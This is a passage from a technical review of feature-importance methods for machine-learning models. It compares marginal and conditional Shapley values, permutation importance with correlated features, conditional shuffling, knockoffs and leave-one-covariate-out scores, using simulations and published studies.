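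Frye and colleagues ran another experiment, in which the right answer is less debatable. They simulated 10,000 cases with 20 features each. In a normal case, every feature is a noisy reading of one hidden value, 0 or 1. In the 1 percent of cases that are outliers, the first five features are readings of the opposite value. A tree-based outlier detector classified every case correctly, and a good explanation of an outlier should give its five highest scores to those five features. Marginal values failed this test for about a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values failed far less often. Marginal values do worse because the procedure splices cases with hidden value 0 onto cases with hidden value 1, which creates new outliers. This is a strong result for models whose output depends on whether features fit together,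 but it has less bearing on a model such as A, which extrapolates predictably.

Frye and colleagues also show that as a model's predicted probabilities approach the true ones, the conditional v(S) approaches the probability of the outcome given the features in S, so the conditional values describe the population and no longer depend on the particular model. To check this, they trained a random forest to predict whether people had used LSD from their use of ten other drugs, then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features. The Shapley values computed from the accuracy of these forests agreed with the conditional values of the original forest.

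### An objection to both rules

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice a "catch-22". With marginal values, an analyst has to run the model on inputs unlike its training data. In their example, a model has features X1, X2 and X3, where X3 is the product of X1 and X2. If the analyst sets X1 and X2 but draws X3 at random, X3 will almost never equal that product.

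Conditional values avoid such inputs, but they depend on which features the analyst counts as players. Kumar and colleagues show this by adding a redundant copy of a feature. In the running example, suppose the bank's file lists each person's home value in both dollars and euros, so X3 is a copy of X2. Model A still uses only income. At the input (1, 1), the conditional credit of income falls from 0.55 to 0.40, and each of the two home values gets 0.30. If the file lists the home value nine times, income gets only 0.19, although neither the model nor the information in the file has changed. Marginal values stay at 1 for income and 0 for every copy. Kumar and colleagues point out that if one feature is sensitive and the other is a seemingly harmless duplicate, two fairness audits of the same model could report different numbers.

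They conclude that Shapley values are unsuitable as a general solution to feature importance. Chen and colleagues reply in their 2022 survey that many other explanation methods also have marginal and conditional versions for the same reason, and they compare the difficulty to multicollinearity in regression. This seems right, since an analyst who switched from Shapley values to permutation importance would still have to choose between a marginal and a conditional form. But the reply doesn't solve the problem of the extra copies. An analyst who reports conditional values should at least say which features shared the credit.

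### True to the model or true to the data

In 2020, Chen and colleagues proposed that each rule suits a different task. Marginal values are "true to the model" and conditional values are "true to the data". Their three experiments support the proposal to different degrees.

The health experiment used data on 25,535 people from NHANES, an American health and nutrition survey, collected between 1999 and 2014. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, deliberately leaving out body mass index. The marginal value of body mass index was necessarily zero because the model does not use it. When they included it among the features that share the conditional credit, it received some and the other features received less. This is an example in real data of the dependence on the choice of players that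 Kumar and colleagues describe.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the credit conditional values give to features a model doesn't use could reveal when a lender has excluded a sensitive attribute but the model still depends on it through proxies. They add that a plain analysis of correlations could find the proxies too. The credit for body mass index also doesn't show whether adding it to the model would improve the predictions, because it might be redundant once waist circumference is known.

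Chen and colleagues ran the loan experiment on records from LendingClub, a company that arranged loans between individuals. They fitted a logistic regression, which is linear in the log odds of default (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to that of repayment). For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to their means, one after another. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. They take this as evidence that marginal values are more helpful to a rejected applicant who wants to know what to change.

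But the test was almost bound to come out this way, because setting one feature to its mean lowers the log odds by exactly that feature's marginal Shapley value, as in any linear model. Ranking features by marginal value, highest first, therefore sorts them by the quantity that the test measures, and no other order can do better. The running example shows how the conditional ranking can do worse. Suppose that a higher output of Model A means a higher risk, and that an applicant is at (1, 1.5). The conditional values are about 0.33 for X1 and 0.68 for X2, so the ranking puts X2 first, but changing X2 does not change the model's output.

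The experiment shows that the difference matters with real loan data, and it answers the question of which entries in the file are driving the bank software's score. It is weaker evidence about how to advise applicants, because people can't set their age to the average, and paying off a debt may change several entries together. Kumar and colleagues give another reason for caution, which applies to both rules. If a model with a single, standard normal input is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², a person with x = 1 has a Shapley value of +2. Raising x further would lower her score, which is already the highest possible, but she might infer the opposite from the positive Shapley value.

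In the cancer experiment, which concerns discovery, Chen and colleagues used real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. They simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, so they knew which genes were the true causes. They fitted a Lasso, ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values, and counted how many of the 40 appeared near the top. At each position in the list, the conditional ranking had included more of the 40 than the marginal ranking, and both did better than chance.

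The likely reason is that a Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, and the one it keeps may be the wrong one. If a Lasso in the running example had dropped X1, the true cause, and settled on f(x) = 0.9x2, the marginal values at (1, 1) would be (0, 0.9), which give the cause no credit. The conditional values would be about (0.41, 0.50), which give it some. But when the model has selected the right feature, conditional values also give credit to a correlated feature that has no effect. Whether they help to find causes therefore depends on how often the model selects the wrong member of a group and how many correlated features with no effect receive credit.

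Chen and colleagues then got much the same benefit faster by replacing the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a linear regression whose penalty encourages correlated features to share weight. The Elastic Net's marginal values recovered more of the true genes than the Lasso's, and did about as well as the conditional values had. Tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while estimating what they needed for the conditional values took six hours on a laptop. The experiment therefore shows that spreading credit can help in a search for causes, but not that the spreading has to come from the value function.

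"True to the data" is also a misleading label for the conditional values of a poor model, because they are averages of that model's output. If a bank's model used only the applicant's shoe size, and shoe size were independent of income, income would get a conditional value of zero, however well income predicts repayment. Frye and colleagues' convergence result applies only to models close to the best possible one. An analyst needs evidence that the model predicts well before using conditional values to learn about the population.

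### Estimating the conditional distribution

Computing conditional values requires estimating $E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ for as many as $2^d$ subsets of $d$ features, which adds estimation error.

The direct approach is to average the model's output over the rows that match the known features exactly. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this fails when every value in the explained input is unique in the data, as is often the case with continuous measurements, because the only matching row is then the input itself. The first feature in each ordering gets all the credit, so averaging over the orderings gives every feature the same share, regardless of the model. Accepting near matches helps, but in the diabetes data the credits changed with how close a match had to be, and the data don't determine how close that should be.

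Aas and colleagues use a graded version of near matching, in which a row counts for less the further its known features are from those of the explained input. They also offer two methods that assume a shape for the whole distribution. If the features are jointly normal, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the unknown features are normal too once the others are known, and their mean is

$$\mu_{\bar S} + \Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S - \mu_S).$$

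With two standardised features, this reduces to the correlation times the known value, as in the running example. The Gaussian copula relaxes the normality assumption by putting each feature on a normal scale according to its rank, applying the normal formulas there, and converting the results back. It allows for skewed features such as income, but still assumes that the dependence between features has the normal form.

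Frye and colleagues developed two neural-network methods. One trains a generative model to produce realistic values for the missing features given any subset of known ones. The other trains a surrogate model to predict the original model's output from whichever features are known, without filling in the rest. Because the surrogate minimises squared error, training pushes its predictions towards the conditional expectation of that output.

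Frye and colleagues measured how well each method predicts the model's output from partial inputs. The drug data has few features, all binary, so they could compute the lowest possible error, 0.0436. The surrogate came very close, at 0.0441, while the generative model had an error of 0.0536 and marginal averaging 0.0634. On handwritten digits, the errors were 0.0121 for the surrogate, 0.0257 for the generative model and 0.0448 for marginal averaging. The surrogate also needed about a tenth as many runs of the original model. But the analyst has to train a new surrogate for every model, while a generative model of the data works for any model that uses the same features.

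*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) tested a wider range of methods on simulated data with different degrees of dependence. Methods that assumed the correct distribution, or one close to it, gave the most accurate values. When the distribution is unknown, as it usually is with real data, the study recommends either using a generative method or estimating the conditional expectations with regressions of the same form as the model, such as linear regressions for a linear model.

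Outside simulations, it is hard to tell how good an estimate of a conditional expectation is because, as Chen and colleagues note in the 2022 survey, the true value is known only in very simple cases, such as artificial normal data. Software labeled as conditional may not estimate these expectations well. An older version of TreeSHAP approximates them from the number of training cases in each branch, but Frye and colleagues found in the LSD experiment that its values roughly followed the marginal ones. Kumar and colleagues add that it cannot credit a feature that appears in none of the trees, even though crediting such features distinguishes conditional values from marginal ones.

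### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers disagree even on which rule is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional values as standard and leaves marginal values aside. It estimates the conditional expectations with tabular foundation models, networks pretrained to make predictions for new tables of data. Gnasso reports that much recent methodological work has adopted the marginal rule because of its causal interpretation. Both descriptions can be accurate because the original SHAP paper defines the values conditionally, while the most widely used software computes marginal values.

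Analysts now commonly choose the distribution according to the question they want to answer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends marginal values for debugging a model or studying its mechanism, and conditional values for measuring predictive importance in the observed population. Chen and colleagues proposed a similar division in 2020. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also mentions a compromise in which the analyst computes the marginal quantity but fills in only combinations of features that resemble real data.

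Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, extend the choice to agents, programs that learn to act from rewards. They ask how much each feature of a situation contributed to the probability of an action. When some features are unknown, they use the conditional distribution, averaging the agent's action probabilities over the situations it encounters that match the known features. They prove that this gives the closest approximation, in squared error, to the agent's full behaviour. Their framework can also use the marginal distribution. Under the conditional version, two agents that would react identically in the situation under study can get different attributions if they behave differently elsewhere, because an agent's actions affect which situations it encounters.

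Some papers propose rules between the two. *RelShap* (2026) considers a linear model with two features in which X1 determines X2, as a date of birth determines a birth year. When X1 is known, X2 is filled in exactly, but when only X2 is known, X1 is still drawn from its marginal distribution. This moves half of the credit X2 would get under the marginal rule to X1. A feature that the model ignores gets credit for determining a feature the model uses, but not for being determined by one. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) keeps the conditional rule but allows only feature subsets that fit a known causal structure.

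*Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) applies the conditional rule to the model f(x) = x1 + x2 + x1x2, where both features are standard normal and their correlation is ρ. The conditional credit of X1 contains the term −ρx2²/2, so it changes with the square of the other feature. The paper describes newer value functions designed to remove this kind of mixing. They replace conditional expectations with oblique projections, which are a different way of reducing f to a function of the known features.

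Statistical uncertainty has received less attention. Gnasso notes that neither shapr, which grew out of the work of Aas and colleagues, nor the newer xplainfi provides confidence intervals with established guarantees for conditional Shapley importance. His method is meant to supply them for importance across a population. Without these intervals, a small positive score for a feature the model does not use could reflect real dependence in the population or an error in the estimated distribution.

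## Why can shuffling a correlated feature mislead?

The choice between marginal and conditional draws arose for permutation importance years before SHAP. Shuffling a feature breaks its link with the other features as well as with the outcome. Researchers soon used Breiman's measure with random forests to identify influential genes, and by 2008 some had noticed that correlated features got suspiciously high scores.

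### Early reports from random forests

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, simulated 12 features. The first four had correlations of 0.9 with one another, and the rest were independent. The outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise, with weights of 5, 5, 2 and 0 for the correlated features and −5, −5, −2 and 0 for the next four. The correlated features scored much higher than the next four, even though the weights in the two groups were the same size. Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010), in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, reused this design. When each split could use only one randomly chosen feature, all four correlated features scored higher than the uncorrelated ones, including X4, which has a weight of zero.

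Part of the reason is how forests are built. A decision tree divides the training cases by a threshold on one feature at a time, then predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each final group, or leaf. To choose the first split, the algorithm compares features one at a time. X4 has a correlation of about 0.79 with the outcome because it is a proxy for the first three features, while X5, with a weight of −5, has a correlation of only −0.36. Many trees therefore split on X4. The resulting forest depends on X4, so some of X4's high score describes the forest accurately.

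Strobl and colleagues found a second reason. Shuffling a feature leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged only if the feature is independent of both the outcome and the other features. A positive score can therefore reflect dependence on either, though people usually read it as evidence about the outcome alone. But correlation among the features is not enough to produce a high score. When Nicodemus and colleagues set all the weights to zero, the correlated features scored only about 0.014 higher than the others, a difference they considered negligible.

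They also doubted that "bias" was always the right word, since a geneticist may welcome a high score for a harmless marker next to a disease-causing variant. The letter *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature* likewise calls such scores "not outright wrong", because there are several concepts of importance for correlated features.

Other early studies found that permutation importance became worse at detecting relevant features as correlation rose. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, derived a formula that helps to explain this. Suppose that the data are normal and that two features with variance 1 have correlation c with each other and the same covariance τ with the outcome. In the best predictor, each feature scores

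$$2\left(\frac{\tau}{1+c}\right)^2 .$$

If τ is 0.5, the score falls from 0.50 at c = 0 to 0.14 at c = 0.9. An independent feature whose covariance with the outcome is only 0.3 scores 0.18, so it ranks above the correlated features at c = 0.9. The scores fall because overlapping features need smaller weights to produce the same covariance with the outcome. If the weights are fixed instead, as in the simulation by Strobl and colleagues, the scores computed from the best predictor do not change with the correlation. Some property of the forests must therefore cause the inflation.

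### Predictions where there are no data

*Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021, the final version of Hooker and Mentch's 2019 paper) traces the problem to extrapolation, which means evaluating a model on combinations of feature values that its training data hardly contain. In the running example, X1 and X2 usually differ by less than half a standard deviation. Shuffling X1 gives about 34 percent of cases a wider gap than 99.7 percent of real cases have. The score then depends heavily on the model's output for people unlike anyone in the training data.

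Their main simulation has 2,000 observations of ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1. The outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus a little noise. The first five features have a weight of 1, and the others have weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. A Gaussian copula links the first two with a correlation of 0.9. In random forests and neural networks, but not in linear regression, shuffling ranked the correlated pair above the three other features with a weight of 1, and often above a feature with a larger weight.

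A smaller example shows the mechanism in trees. The outcome is x1 plus noise, and x2 is closely correlated with x1 but has no effect. If we plot x2 against x1, the training cases lie along a diagonal. Suppose shuffling produces a case with x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0.1, in an empty corner of the plot. Every leaf of a tree is a rectangle that contains some training cases, so the leaf covering this corner must extend to the diagonal. If the tree has split finely on x1, the leaf is narrow and tall. It extends up to cases near (0.9, 0.9), and the tree correctly predicts about 0.9. If the tree has split finely on x2, the leaf is short and wide. It extends across to cases near (0.1, 0.1), and the tree wrongly predicts about 0.1.

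On real cases, trees of both kinds predict almost equally well, so training barely distinguishes them. The forest averages their predictions and outputs something between 0.1 and 0.9 in the corners, so it resembles Model A near the diagonal and Model B in the corners. Shuffling x2 therefore changes the forest's output and raises its error, so x2 gets a positive score even though the outcome does not depend on it.

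Neural networks go wrong differently, by fluctuating arbitrarily away from the diagonal. Hooker and colleagues trained 100 small networks on data of this kind and found that they disagreed much more there than near the diagonal. These fluctuations add to the error after shuffling, which raises the importance score.

The tree mechanism explains how x2 takes over some of the role of x1, but not why both correlated features gained importance in the main simulation. Hooker and colleagues suggest that because these features rise and fall together, their joint signal is stronger than that of two independent features. Trees then split on them more often, and the smaller leaves reduce the forest's usual tendency to pull extreme predictions towards the middle.

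The way software computes the score can add to the inflation. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, found that popular packages implement three different versions of Breiman's measure. For instance, scikit-learn measures the rise in the whole forest's error, while ranger measures the rise for each tree and averages the results. As an extreme example, suppose the outcome is X1 + X2 plus noise, and both features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Half the trees use only X1 and half use only X2. The best prediction from X1 alone is 1.9 times X1, so shuffling X1 raises the error of the first half by 7.22 and doesn't change the error of the second, for an average rise of 3.61 per tree. The whole forest's error rises by only 1.99, close to the rise of 2 that a perfect model would show for an independent feature with the same weight.

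The inflation also depends on the model. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, reran the ten-feature simulation. The forest again inflated the linked pair's scores, but this time the neural network did not. The network and the linear regression each explained about 99 percent of the variance in new data, while the forest explained 85 percent. The network probably avoided the inflation because it had learned something close to the true linear function, which also gives correct outputs in the corners.

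### Scores from a model that extrapolates correctly

Extrapolation does not account for all of the difference between ordinary and conditional permutation scores. In a linear model fitted by least squares, the ordinary score is twice the squared coefficient β_j times the feature's variance. Hooker and colleagues also prove that redrawing the feature given the others gives an expected score of about

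$$2\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j \mid X_{-j}).$$

Scores from retraining also shrink in proportion to this conditional variance, which is the part of the feature's variation that the other features can't predict. For X1 in Model A, the two scores are 2 and 0.38. Model A is exactly right everywhere, even in the corners, so none of this gap comes from extrapolation error.

Bénard and colleagues split the limit of Breiman's measure, as the sample grows, into three terms. For X1 in Model A, the first is 0.19, the variance of the output that remains once X2 is known. The second is 1, the same variance after the shuffle, when X2 no longer carries any information about X1. The third is 0.81, the average squared shift in the expected output for a person with a given X2. At a correlation of zero, the terms would be 1, 1 and 0, which also add up to 2. They consider only the first term useful for choosing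 features, because it equals the accuracy lost by retraining without the feature. Their own measure, Sobol-MDA, estimates this term from the existing forest, without retraining.

Their proof assumes that the data have positive density everywhere in the features' range, so a large enough sample would fill the corners. The objection therefore applies even without extrapolation. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) states a similar condition for estimating permutation importance reliably, and notes that conditional permutation does not need it. In practice, the corners are often empty because some combinations of feature values are impossible.

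An analyst can check how far shuffling moves cases from the data. *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) proposes a test for random forests that measures the distance from each shuffled case to the training cases in the leaves where it lands, and compares it with the distance after shuffling an artificial noise feature. The test clearly flagged two features with a correlation of 0.75 (p-values of 0.0001 to 0.0002) and did not flag the independent features. At a correlation of 0.25, the results were ambiguous. The test also becomes unreliable when there are many features, because all distances become similar, and problems had already appeared by 250 features.

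Foote and Krizanc treat a feature's conditional score as its true importance, and they judge the test by whether it flags features whose ordinary score is well above that. But by the formulas above, a correlation of 0.75 makes the ordinary score about 2.3 times the conditional one even in a linear model that extrapolates perfectly, so the distances are better evidence of extrapolation than the gap between the two scores.

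### Keeping the new cases realistic

The oldest remedy is to shuffle only among similar cases. Strobl and colleagues divide the data into a grid, using the thresholds at which a tree splits the correlated features, and shuffle the feature of interest within each cell. In their simulation, the correlated features with a weight of 5 then scored about the same as the uncorrelated features with a weight of −5. Correlated features with small or zero weights still scored too high, though by much less than before.

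Strobl and colleagues present this as a better reflection of the features' true influence, but exact conditioning would not have produced equal scores. Given the other three correlated features, X1 keeps about 13 percent of its variance, so its score in a linear model would be about 13 percent of X5's. The grid was probably too coarse to hold the other features fixed. Nicodemus and colleagues grew the trees to a different depth and found that the uncorrelated features scored higher than the correlated ones when each split had several candidate features.

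Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, later treated this as a matter of degree. Their revised method uses a threshold to decide which correlated features to condition on, and changing it moves the score between a marginal and a fully conditional measure. They illustrate the choice with a company that has developed two screening tests for a disease. If a clinic will use only one test, a more marginal measure is suitable. If it will add one of them to an established test, the company needs to know what each contributes beyond that test.

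Conditional permutation is only as good as the estimate of the conditional distribution. Burk and colleagues' software offers several ways to generate the new values. Drawing from a normal distribution is fast but works only for continuous features. Adversarial random forests, which learn to generate realistic data, also handle categories but take more computation.

Another remedy is to shuffle the feature in the training data and train a new model. The new model learns not to rely on the shuffled feature, so its predictions don't depend on the empty corners, and it has as many inputs as the original. In Hooker and colleagues' simulation, this method, conditional permutation and retraining without the feature all ranked the features in the same order. They also compared permute-and-retrain with ordinary shuffling on hourly bicycle rentals, using a random forest with 14 features. Temperature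 looked important under ordinary shuffling and quite unimportant after retraining. The season and the hour already indicate roughly how warm it is, so this result doesn't show that cyclists ignore the weather.

Knockoffs are artificial copies of the features, built without using the outcome, that have the same dependence structure as the originals. Replacing a feature with its knockoff should therefore give a realistic case. Building exact knockoffs requires the distribution of the features, which analysts rarely know.

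In a paper released in April 2026, Borgonovo and colleagues combine these ideas with a Gaussian transformation. Their first method shuffles prediction errors, as Fisher and colleagues had suggested, but first converts each feature to a normal scale by rank. In the original units, the same procedure can produce values outside the feature's range. Their second method generates knockoffs on the normal scale. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that both methods preserve the distribution of the features if a Gaussian copula describes their dependence.

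The rerun of the ten-feature simulation was built to satisfy that assumption. Both methods gave scores close to the exact conditional values for the linear regression and the neural network, but the forest's scores varied more. However, the exact conditional value of each linked feature is 0.033, compared with 0.167 when the features are independent. Borgonovo and colleagues call these conditional values the ground truth, so by their standard, ordinary shuffling is wrong even for the linear regression, which extrapolates correctly.

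Their results on the Boston Housing data, which cover 506 neighbourhoods, are more persuasive evidence that extrapolation does harm. They fitted a linear regression that included products of pairs of features. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots gave a score of about 220, although the variance of house values was only 84. Restricted shuffling reduced the score to 0.72. SHAP values had the same problem. For one neighbourhood with a predicted value of $6,000, SHAP credited the property tax rate with $448,000, because the calculation used artificial cases with predictions as low as minus $1 million.

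The random forest's scores hardly changed under restricted shuffling, although forests had been the worst affected in the simulation. One reason may be that a forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it can't predict a value outside their range, while a regression with product terms can. The two restricted methods also disagreed. For the regression's zoning feature, the knockoff version gave 54 and the other gave 0.72. An analyst therefore can't assume that a restricted score is accurate just because the method avoids the worst combinations.

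### Shuffling as a test of the model

Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, object that conditional scores understate the importance of correlated features, which they consider as serious a fault as extrapolation. Suppose a linear model gives X1 and X2 a weight of 1 each and an independent feature X3 a weight of 0.45. If the correlation between X1 and X2 is 0.9, the conditional score ranks X3 above both, though a one-unit change in X1 moves the output more than twice as much as a one-unit change in X3. They add that conditioning may not even prevent extrapolation when there are many features, because the groups of "similar" cases must then be broad enough to contain some cases to shuffle.

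Their alternative stays near the data by changing a feature in small steps, each starting from real cases, and adding up the changes in output. The score is the variance of these accumulated effects. For a linear model, it equals the squared weight times the feature's variance, which gives (1, 0) for Model A and (0.25, 0.25) for Model B. This recovers the weights without evaluating the model in the empty corners. Borgonovo and colleagues tried a related index, and it gave the linked pair in the simulation the same importance as other features with a weight of 1. That result differs from their conditional ground truth, but it is correct for someone who wants to know the model's weights.

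Small steps and conditional draws don't show what a model does when a correlation breaks. The model's output in the empty corners does, so it isn't an artefact for someone asking that question. Suppose that the bank used the forest from the smaller case, with x1 as income and x2 as home value. It would score a high earner in a cheap home too low, and an auditor would want to know this. The housing regression would output minus $1 million for some inputs, and anyone who might give it unusual data should know that too. Its score of 220 is a fair warning about the regression, but it would badly mislead someone who wanted to know what determines house prices.

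Permutation importance is crude even for this purpose, because it compares the prediction for a shuffled case with the outcome of the original person. When Model A receives a new x1, its output is correct for the new input, but any difference from the old outcome adds to the measured error. An auditor who wants to know how the model behaves can record the change in its output instead. Shuffling also produces combinations of features, some of them impossible, in proportions that may have little to do with those in the model's future inputs. Choosing plausible unusual cases and examining the outputs directly would be more informative. Networks that agree on ordinary cases can also differ greatly on unusual ones, so the findings apply only to the network the auditor tested and may change after retraining on the same data.

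## What is learned by removing a feature and retraining?

Researchers planning an HIV vaccine trial want participants at high risk of infection, and they estimate that risk from demographic details, laboratory tests and questionnaires about behaviour. *Assessing variable importance in survival analysis using machine learning* (Wolock, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) notes that some of this information may not be worth the expense or burden of collecting if it adds little to the predictions. LOCO suits the decision about whether to drop the questionnaire because it retrains the model without the answers, and the retrained model might get much the same information from the laboratory tests. Shuffling the answers in an existing model doesn't account for this, because that model was trained to use them.

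### When other features fill the gap

In the running example, X1's LOCO score is only 0.19 because the retrained model makes up most of the loss with X2. The same reasoning gives a formula for any linear population. Suppose the best predictor is $\mu(x) = \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_d x_d$. Someone who lacks X_j can still estimate it from the other features, and the best estimate is its conditional mean, $\nu_j(X_{-j}) = E[X_j \mid X_{-j}]$. The best predictor without X_j therefore keeps all the other terms and replaces $\beta_j X_j$ with $\beta_j \nu_j(X_{-j})$. The two predictors differ by $\beta_j (X_j - \nu_j(X_{-j}))$. Under squared error, the rise in error equals the average square of that difference:

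$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j = \beta_j^2 \; E\bigl[(X_j - \nu_j(X_{-j}))^2\bigr].$$

The second factor is the part of the feature's variance that the other features don't explain. For two standardised normal features with correlation ρ, it is 1 − ρ², which falls from 1 when ρ = 0 to 0.19 when ρ = 0.9 and 0.02 when ρ = 0.99. It is zero for a perfect duplicate, however large the coefficient. Verdinelli and Wasserman call this effect "correlation distortion". They accept that the zero is technically correct, but expect people to misread it as evidence that the outcome does not depend on the feature.

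If a feature scores zero, an analyst can drop it alone without losing accuracy. But two duplicate features both score zero, and dropping both would lose everything they contributed. The same problem can arise when neither feature is a copy of the other. In an example from Du and colleagues, X1 is the square of X2, X2 is symmetric around zero, and the outcome depends only on X1. Removing X1 doesn't reduce accuracy because a model can compute it from X2, and removing X2 doesn't because the model can use X1 directly. Both features score zero, although together they contain all the predictive information.

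For any best predictor under squared error, linear or not, LOCO is the average variance of its prediction once the other features are known, $E[\mathrm{Var}(\mu(X) \mid X_{-j})]$. Du and colleagues use this to prove that LOCO is exactly half the conditional permutation score. An analyst who can model the features well can therefore estimate LOCO without retraining. This relation may not hold for other measures of error.

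### Four cases with ten features

Verdinelli and Wasserman compare LOCO with the error-based Shapley value in the equation

$$Y = \beta X_1 + \gamma X_2 + \dots + \gamma X_d + \varepsilon.$$

They ask how important X1 is when it alone affects the outcome (γ = 0) and when only the other features do (β = 0). In each situation the features are either independent or exact copies of one another. With ten features of variance 1, X1 gets these scores:

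| Case | Features in the equation | Dependence | LOCO | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only X1 | Independent | β² | β² |
| 2 | Only X1 | Exact copies | 0 | β²/10 |
| 3 | All except X1 | Independent | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | All except X1 | Exact copies | 0 | 8.1γ² |

In Case 2, any one of the ten copies predicts as well as all of them, so the first copy added in the Shapley calculation gets all the credit. Each copy is added first in a tenth of the orders, so X1 gets a tenth of the importance it had in Case 1, though it is still the only feature in the equation.

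In Case 4, the nine other features together contribute 9γ times their common value, which explains a variance of 81γ². The ten copies again share this equally, so X1 gets γ²(d − 1)²/d, or 8.1γ². The preprint gives γ²d², or 100γ², which can't follow from the definition because it exceeds the total being divided. Even the corrected score is about eight times what X2 would get if the features were independent, although X1 has no role in the equation.

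Verdinelli and Wasserman conclude that both measures can be quite misleading. With exact copies, however, no measure could do what they ask. If β in Case 2 equals 9γ, Cases 2 and 4 produce identical data and differ only in how the equation is written, so any score computed from the population must be the same in both. The criticism is stronger when the correlation is just below 1, because the two equations then make different predictions for the rare inputs where the features disagree, yet the Shapley values barely change.

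### The case for sharing the credit

Defenders of Shapley values start from the explained variance that LOCO assigns to no feature. In the running example, X1 and X2 together explain a variance of 1, but their LOCO scores add up to 0.19, so 0.81 goes to neither feature. In Case 2, all ten features score zero although the group explains β². Verdinelli and Wasserman quote Williamson and Feng (2020), who argue that Shapley values address this problem because two collinear features that each predict the outcome get the same positive score. Verdinelli and Wasserman also quote *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, which presents the equal division of a joint contribution as a way to overcome the problem of correlation. Owen and Prieur's derivation of a nearly even split for strongly correlated normal inputs fits the same view.

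Verdinelli and Wasserman agree that Shapley values distribute the shared signal, but doubt that this solves anything. They see no reason why importance scores should add up to a total, especially when features interact. They also ask why a feature's score should depend on every possible submodel, when most submodels predict badly. LOCO is easy to interpret as the rise in error from dropping a feature, but they don't know how someone should interpret a Shapley value of 7.2. Computing Shapley values can also require fitting thousands of submodels, because, as Williamson and Feng showed, the number an analyst must fit grows in proportion to the sample size.

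The objection about meaning seems overstated, since a Shapley value is the average reduction in error over all orders in which the features can be added. But few decisions depend on that average. X2 reduces the error by 0.81 if the bank has no other information and by nothing if it already has X1. Its Shapley value of 0.405 is wrong for the bank in either case, though reasonable for someone who has to divide the explained variance between the two features. Wolock and colleagues define importance relative to whichever features the analyst takes as given, so she can choose the comparison that matches her decision.

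### Taking the correlation out of the score

Verdinelli and Wasserman propose their own axioms. A feature should score zero if and only if the best predictor does not use it. The score should not depend on how the feature is related to the others. In a linear model, the score should equal the feature's squared coefficient.

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, had already designed such a measure. It asks what LOCO would have been if the feature had been independent of the others, while the outcome depended on all of them exactly as it does now. In the later paper, which also divides by the feature's variance, the definition is

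$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{Var}(X_j)} \iint \bigl(\mu(x_j, x_{-j}) - \mu_0(x_{-j})\bigr)^2 \, p(x_j)\, p(x_{-j})\, dx_j\, dx_{-j},$$

where $\mu_0(x_{-j})$ is the average of μ over the feature's marginal distribution. The running example gives 1 for X1 and 0 for X2 at any correlation below 1.

To estimate the decorrelated score, an analyst has to pair each person's X_j with every other person's remaining features and run the fitted predictor on the combinations, so the score depends on extrapolation, as it does after shuffling. Verdinelli and Wasserman simulated an outcome equal to five times one feature plus noise, and added a second feature close to three times the square of the first. The simulated data had no cases far from that curve, and the estimated score was much too small.

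Statistical theory offers a correction for this bias, but it weights each person's prediction error by

$$\frac{p(x_j)\,p(x_{-j})}{p(x_j, x_{-j})}.$$

In the running example, a person at (1, 1) gets a weight of about 0.27 and a person at (1, −1) gets about 3,500. Most samples contain nobody like the second person, and in a sample that did, she would dominate the estimate. So the correction is least reliable when the correlation is strongest, which is when an analyst would most want a decorrelated score. If the features are exact copies, the data contain no information away from the diagonal. Verdinelli and Wasserman would then rather say that the feature's importance can't be estimated than report a small number.

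The 2021 paper suggests filling the gap with assumptions. If the feature has a linear effect that adds to an unknown function of the others, the undivided score is β²Var(X_j), and the analyst only has to estimate β. How well this works depends on how well the linear effect describes people who aren't in the data. A cruder option is to discard any feature whose correlation with the one of interest exceeds 0.5 and compute ordinary LOCO with the rest.

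In the end, Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend a normalised LOCO, which divides the ordinary score by the variance that the other features leave unexplained:

$$\frac{E\bigl[(\mu(X) - \mu_{-j}(X_{-j}))^2\bigr]}{E\bigl[(X_j - \nu_j(X_{-j}))^2\bigr]}.$$

For X1, the normalized score is 0.19/0.19 = 1. In any linear model, this score recovers the squared coefficient, and it uses only combinations of features that really occur. For exact copies, it is 0/0 and therefore undefined. The preprint lists its value in Case 2 as β², but that is only the limit as the correlation approaches 1. At high correlations below 1, the division magnifies errors. At a correlation of 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the ordinary score becomes an error of 0.5.

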